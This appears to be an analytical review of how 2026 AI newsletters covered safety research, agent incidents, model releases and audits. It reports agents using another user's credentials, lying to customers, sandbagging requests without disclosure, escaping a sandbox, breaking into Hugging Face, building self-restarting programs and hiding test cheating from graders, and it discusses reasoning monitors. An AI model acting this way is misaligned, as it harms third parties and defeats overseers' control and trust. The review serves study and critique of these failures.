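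The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a separate judge scores them. Some of the time, the researchers rewarded the answer as usual, for qualities such as correctness and style. The rest of the time, they asked the model, after it had answered, to list every requirement the answer should have met and report whether it had met them. They rewarded this report only for being complete and accurate. The writers describe the split as unspecified, but according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the confession training ran 25 percent of the time.

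In 11 of the researchers' 12 tests, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. The writers give more detail on five tests of hallucination, the production of made-up facts, and report a combined figure of 81.4 percent for cases in which the model either did not hallucinate or admitted that it had. By their numbers, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases and did not admit it in 2.9 percent, so it confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations. But in 11 percent of cases it confessed to hallucinations that had not happened, which is about a fifth of the answers that contained none. A developer who relied on confessions would catch most of the hallucinations but also get many false alarms.

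A model could learn to fool the judge of its confessions, just as models learn to fool the judges of their answers. The writers don't raise this obvious objection, but some of the researchers answered it in a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance, training favours the trick. Once the model has cheated, though, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward than a lie that works half the time. Confessing also doesn't reduce the reward the model earned for its original answer.

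They had some evidence for this argument. In one experiment, they asked a model for text whose sentences had to contain set numbers of words, and scored it with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge got worse at spotting these failures as training went on. Yet the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate until nearly all were right.

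The writers mention the main limit, that a model won't confess to behaviour it doesn't know is wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and leave out something nobody thought to ask about. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads the model's written reasoning, might catch that behaviour. In their early comparison of the two methods, a monitor given the confessions did worse in many cases than one given the reasoning. Some of those tests weren't a fair comparison, because they measured the influence of a hint or a bias rather than wrongdoing.

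Under "Why it matters", the writers say that developers can use confessions to monitor a model and stop undesired behaviour. The claim about monitoring is the stronger one, because a model confesses after it has answered. A developer could then withhold the answer, but the researchers describe the method as a way to report misalignment, not prevent it.

The tone of "We're thinking" is warmer than it was a year earlier. The writers say they always hesitate to anthropomorphise models, but suggest that the work may be a step towards "something that resembles a conscience". However, people expect a conscience to hold somebody back before they misbehave, and this training left the reward for the original misbehaviour in place.

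### What a model learns from pleasing an audience

A second research story that month covered a study by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, which tested whether a common business goal could make a model less honest. The story is the last in The Batch's *Agents Go Shopping, Intelligence Redefined, Better Text in Pictures*, an issue whose letter is about countries that want to use AI without depending on the United States.

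Researchers had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles, and told it to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two versions of a message and chose one, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages and the characters' comments, then had GPT-4o check new messages for misleading or harmful content.

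The trained model's posts beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. In the elections test, the trained model won 53 percent of the time, and disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.23 percent. The writers accurately report these results and a smaller effect in sales.

They left out half of the experiment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had trained a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and on social media its disinformation fell. These are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training:

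| Flagged content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

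Nine of the ten changes are for the worse, so the general finding holds, but the exception is on the measure that produced the story's most striking number. The issue's headline, "Higher Engagement Means Worse Alignment", is too strong for these results. The story's own title says only that such training "can" degrade alignment.

The percentages make the sales result look stronger than it is. The researchers tested 1,024 products, so misrepresentation rose from about nine pitches to about 13. The trained Qwen model also didn't become noticeably more persuasive, winning only 50.5 percent of the sales contests.

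The writers also omitted that El and Zou saw a problem for governments as well as developers. The researchers call for stronger governance and for incentives that make companies bear the social costs of such systems. They note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election material but that no comparable barrier existed for sales or social media. In "Why it matters", the writers instead give developers sound advice, warning that telling a model to stay faithful to the facts is not enough when its training rewards something else.

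In "We're thinking", the writers call the small simulated audience a significant limitation, and further tests in an expanded version of the paper support their concern. When the researchers replaced the characters with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. But Llama's trained sales pitches, which had gained 5.93 percentage points in persuasiveness with the simulated customers, did about as well with human raters.

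## Agent failures, restricted models and government testing since February 2026

In the research stories of January 2026, scientists had provoked the misbehaviour to study it. From February, the news pages reported increasingly on agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Some of the agents' failures affected people who were not taking part in an experiment.

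The Batch (2026) titled its 6 February issue "OpenClaw Runs Amok". OpenClaw, a free AI agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, became hugely popular in late January. It runs on a user's own computer or in the cloud, and with permission it can read files, send email and spend money. It takes some of its instructions from text files, including SOUL.md, which holds its rules of behaviour. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. The Batch mentions this only in passing, although rules do little to restrain an agent that can rewrite them.

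Badly configured copies of OpenClaw exposed API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid services. Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed millions more. People also published add-ons that stole data. The writers blame these security failures on an open-ended system, an insecure design and inexperienced users. One user claimed that his agent had registered a phone number on its own and called him in the morning to ask "What's up?", which is the closest the story comes to describing an agent running amok.

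In "We're thinking", the writers complain about hype in press reports that compared Moltbook to the arrival of AGI. They say agents "are not there yet, or anywhere close". That is a fair answer to those reports, but an agent can leak a password without general intelligence. The writers do also tell readers to pay careful attention to security. In his letter in the same issue, Ng calls fears of mass job losses overblown so far, and recommends three of his company's courses to readers who want to stay employable.

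A week later, The Batch (2026) covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the company described as sometimes "overly agentic". In one test, researchers asked it to submit a change to a software project without giving it the right credentials. The model found and used another user's access token. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a business for a year, it made a record profit of $8,017.59, partly by lying to a customer about a refund, trying to fix prices with competitors and deceiving suppliers.

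All this appears under "Yes, but" and is left out of the verdict lines. "Why it matters" is about the cost of reasoning, and in "We're thinking" The Batch praises steady improvement in long context, reasoning and tool use. Only a month earlier, it had warned developers about models that become less honest in pursuit of a business goal.

### Who should audit AI

The same February issue has one of the newsletter's few stories about how outsiders might check a developer's claims. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, had founded the AI Verification and Research Institute (Averi), a non-profit that promotes independent audits but doesn't carry them out. Auditors usually get no more access to a model than a paying customer does. They rarely see the training data or code, and their results are hard to compare because developers measure risks differently.

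Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions proposed that auditors state how much confidence their work deserves, on a scale of four levels:

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, such as staff interviews |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Years, with continuous auditing | All internal information |

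The highest level of audit is meant to detect deception. Under the proposal, leading developers should get a first-level audit immediately and a second-level audit within a year. Auditors would examine the company as well as the model, because a model that passes a test may behave differently once the company changes the standing instructions it was tested with.

The writers like the idea of audits. Under "Why it matters", they call the risks of AI "debatable" but say the technology must earn the public's trust, so they value audits partly as a way to reassure people. In their closing comment, they point out that Averi hasn't settled who will do the audits, and they want audits to be affordable, free of political influence and paid for by someone other than the audited company. They don't say who should pay, or whether the law should require audits, as SB 1047 would have done. In his letter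 that week, Ng describes a visit to the Sundance Film Festival and regrets that Hollywood's dislike of AI will lead to more films like *Terminator*, which he thinks discourage useful adoption.

### Governments take an interest in access

In March, The Batch's news story "Anthropic vs. the U.S. Government" covered a conflict over who decides what a model may do. The US Department of War had designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. The two sides had disagreed over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, which also reports that Anthropic had recently dropped a core safety commitment. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the designation legally unsound and promised to challenge it in court. He said it covered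 only the use of Claude in work done directly under the department's contracts, so most customers would be unaffected.

In early April, Anthropic itself limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in software, to a small group of organisations. In May, the American government announced that it would evaluate the most advanced models before their public release. The Batch called this "a sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy, which is accurate, given Vice President Vance's remarks in Paris 15 months earlier.

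On 22 May, "Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder" (The Batch, 2026) reported that Google's security researchers had caught hackers using a language model to find an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool, along with a script to get around two-factor authentication. The researchers believed that a criminal planned to use it on a large scale and that finding it early had prevented this.

The writers explain well why language models change this kind of work. Ordinary tools look for known patterns in code, or feed a program random data until it breaks. A language model can work out what the code is supposed to do and notice where the logic fails, which used to take a human expert. Models can also write malware that rewrites parts of itself each time it spreads to evade antivirus software.

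The story also includes a result from Britain's AI Security Institute, which measures an attack by how long it would take a human. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reliably carry out three-hour attacks, when it had forecast one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed 30-minute attacks when it came out in February. The three-hour figure understates what the newer models could do, because the institute had capped their output at 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text), and they completed longer attacks when it raised the cap.

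The writers warn that the next models may exploit bugs faster than security teams can fix them, but they are optimistic that the current round of patches will make networks safer. Defenders can only patch what they have found, so this optimism depends on giving them the strongest models first. There was some evidence that this worked. Researchers at the security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to break through Apple's defences and reported the flaw to Apple, which began work on a fix. The writers don't call the alarm hype or mention science fiction. The letter above the story is on a different subject, Harvard's decision to ration A grades.

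### Mythos and its public twin

*Behold Mythos!* describes the successor, which Anthropic released in June as Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. The two are the same model, but Fable has classifiers, programs that check each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flags a prompt, Fable either refuses or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

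The Batch covers Anthropic's safety findings in a separate section. The company rated the models' tendency to act against a user's intentions "very low". It believed that Mythos could not replace human experts in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether someone with an undergraduate's technical knowledge could use it for that purpose. The last finding is the most worrying because there are far more such people than experts, but The Batch doesn't mention it in its verdict.

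Another finding is garbled. According to the story, Anthropic worries about a threat to systems with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The phrase was probably meant to describe Mythos, since a capacity for subterfuge makes more sense as a property of the model than of the systems it might threaten. A reader would miss that Anthropic was describing its own model as somewhat capable of deception.

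The story is clearer about a controversy over how Fable handled requests for help with building highly capable AI. At first, Fable deliberately gave worse answers to these requests without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that Fable treats these requests like the others and tells the user.

In "Why it matters", the writers call the split release reasonable while security teams prepare, although they note that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as marketing. This is a concession, because the newsletter prefers to regulate applications rather than models, and Anthropic had restricted the model itself. But in "We're thinking", they object to the limit on building AI, even when the user is notified, and compare it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival applications on Windows.

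The comparison assumes that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. That may be true, but the story includes no explanation from the company, and two stories later the same issue covers Anthropic's concern that AI could start to improve itself. A company with that concern might also want to limit how much its model helps people build more powerful AI. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a researcher could have published results without knowing that the model had spoiled them.

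Ng also objected to Anthropic's terms in his letter that week. Anthropic had announced that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days to help it catch malicious users. Ng wrote that he avoids commercial desktop agents for highly confidential work, partly because such policies can change overnight, as he said Fable's just had. He then presented OpenCoworker, a free, open-source alternative that he and two collaborators were building. His next letter, in The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, opens by discussing how the US government and Anthropic can both control access to AI by restricting what others can do with frontier models. On this subject, the letters and the verdict lines are very similar.

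### "RSI Is the New AGI"

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. In June, Anthropic published figures on its programmers that popularized the term. The Batch reported that Claude wrote or co-wrote 80 percent of the company's code in May 2026, up from less than 5 percent before Anthropic previewed its programming agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code as in early 2023.

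Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good programmer often improves a program by deleting some, but Anthropic had better evidence. In April it shipped more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of 1,000, work that its engineers thought would have taken people four years without AI. It also had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Claude's success rate rose from 65 to 90 percent on routine problems, from under 40 to over 80 percent on substantial ones, and from under 20 to 76 percent on open-ended ones. The story defines open-ended problems as those with unclear criteria for success, so it is unclear how the successes were counted.

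Anthropic described three possible futures. AI might remain less capable than the best human engineers, keep speeding up their work while people stay in control, or become able to improve itself. The company thought the second was the most likely.

The writers then quote three people who doubt how fast or how easily AI could come to improve itself. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expected this to take longer than Anthropic did. Brundage, the founder of Averi, said he was "not that RSI pilled" compared with some others. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. None of the three is quoted as saying that self-improving AI would be harmless. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw some marketing in Anthropic's post, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

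The Batch goes much further than these people do. "Why it matters" calls RSI "distant", without giving a date, and says science-fiction scenarios may work if the goal is to scare people or get their money. Anthropic had again raised the idea of a temporary global pause in AI research. "We're thinking" calls this a bad idea that empowers "doomsayers whose fears are at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving". The writers support regulating dangerous applications but want the underlying technology to improve as quickly as possible.

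This is the harshest verdict on safety concerns in the news pages of 2026, and it contains two mistakes. The writers say that the Future of Life Institute had advocated stopping all AI research, but its 2023 pause letter covered only the training of the most advanced models. This mistake makes the proposal look more extreme than it was. They also make the harmless mistake of placing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on self-improving AI, at the University of California, Berkeley. The institute is an independent non-profit with offices in the city of Berkeley.

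"Distant" also looks less accurate now. By September, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize, as the news pages reported in the Halloween issue. Solving it isn't the same as running an AI laboratory, but it is far beyond fixing bugs on request.

By December the laboratories were openly discussing how to pace development, so the idea of slowing down was no longer confined to people the writers would call doomsayers. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that OpenAI had proposed pacing development by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic replied with its own figures and warned that the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had also been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. One commentator took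 this as a sign that better software could drive rapid progress, which would weaken Barnett's objection about computing power. The low operation count doesn't show that AI designed the improvements, however, and companies may have commercial reasons to favour a speed limit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the field. Ng discussed the attack in his letter in The Batch on 18 September. He thought "the loudest voices stoking fears" had made tremendous headway in the previous two weeks, and he suspected a well-organised publicity campaign. He conceded that it is rational to worry when people directly involved express concern, but saw no increase in the risk of extinction over the previous few months. He wrote that the largest change was in cybersecurity, and that people should take this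 seriously but it would not end the world.

Ng thought the press had exaggerated the attack. Some publications had said that 1,200 agents carried it out. He called this technically accurate but noted that about 1,300 processes were running on his laptop as he wrote. The number alone is no cause for alarm, but his comparison leaves out that the agents assigned one another work and broke into another company. He also blamed OpenAI's monitoring and its faulty sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained the agents. He argued for fixing these rather than pausing AI.

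Ng also complained that reporters treat agents as people. He wrote that if he dents a wall with a hammer, the fault is his and not the hammer's, and that the same goes for an agent he prompts. This is a sound argument about blame, and it would stop a company from blaming its agent. It is less useful for judging danger, because an agent, unlike a hammer, can look for a way around a restriction. Ng admitted that today's agents are unpredictable, but saw no reason why good engineering couldn't make them extremely safe.

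He argued against a pause because adversaries would not slow down, and because engineers have to discover problems before they can fix them, so a ten-year pause would delay safety fixes by about ten years. That delay would follow if researchers could learn only from new models, but they could also use a pause to study existing models, which evidently had many problems.

The first news story under this letter is about the kind of engineering he had in mind. Meta assumed that a malicious web page would eventually fool its personal agent, Muse, so it ran each user's agent on a separate virtual machine to limit the damage. The story lists Meta's test results for the agent among the details the company had not disclosed.

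### Halloween 2026

The news pages gave their own account of the attack in the Halloween issue. "Dawn of the Agents" compares agents to zombies, but it gives more factual detail than Ng's letter.

OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in folder names on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator access to several server clusters and built programs that restarted after being deleted. The figure of 1,200 that Ng had accepted as technically accurate was therefore the number of agents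 that shared messages, not the number that broke in.

The story collects other incidents from several laboratories:

- OpenAI's agents left around 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, sharing answers and ways around the company's network restrictions.
- Another OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though not into patient records.
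- Claude models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, partly by exploiting weak passwords.
- Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems after the security firm Irregular made mistakes in setting up a test. Google says they stopped before finishing each time.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to practise on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

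The writers open by saying that agents "conspired with each other online", but under "How scared should you be" they warn against seeing a conspiracy. The agents had one narrow goal, to pass a test. Most had already got the right answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how the test's grader worked, so they could hide the cheating from a check that the grader didn't perform. The writers add that the agents recognised the break-in as unethical and went ahead anyway.

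Agents that try to hide their cheating from their developers are scheming, however narrow their goal. The writers don't use that word, and they offer the narrow goal as reassurance. The story comes close to the worry, left out of "AI Goes Rogue" in 2019, that a capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal too well. It also describes the agents in the human terms that Ng objected to six weeks earlier.

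Under "Facing the fear", the writers recommend isolated test environments, short-lived credentials and better detection. In *OpenAI's reports into its agents' attack on Hugging Face holds lessons*, Kahn (2026) similarly concludes that nothing can replace access controls and network monitoring for companies in general. OpenAI said monitors reading the models' reasoning would have flagged the attack more than a day in advance, but it had not used them on these tests. The writers conclude, as Ng had, that the answer is better engineering and safety practices rather than a pause.

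That advice addresses only part of the problem The Batch reports. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. A better sandbox contains a cheating agent but doesn't stop it from cheating, and a customer may later run it somewhere less secure. The Batch does say that developers must train agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules, but it doesn't say how, and the laboratories had evidently not managed it.

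The next story in the issue, "AI Bites the Hand That Feeds It", treats AI companies with more suspicion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for most of a year in their work on the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI announced a solution a day after they posted proofs of related results. The company first said it was "unlikely" that its model had learned from their drafts. It then ruled out influence from their prompts of the previous two months, but didn't comment on earlier ones. Buckmaster told *The Washington Post* that he didn't believe the company. The writers also report that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. OpenAI couldn't tell the users because the agents had removed the account details before posting the images.

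Around 20 November 2026, the news pages covered Mythos again in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic had removed safeguards from the restricted model and opened it to more organisations that apply. The news pages reported this in the summary of a story headlined "Claude Fable Gets a Price Cut".
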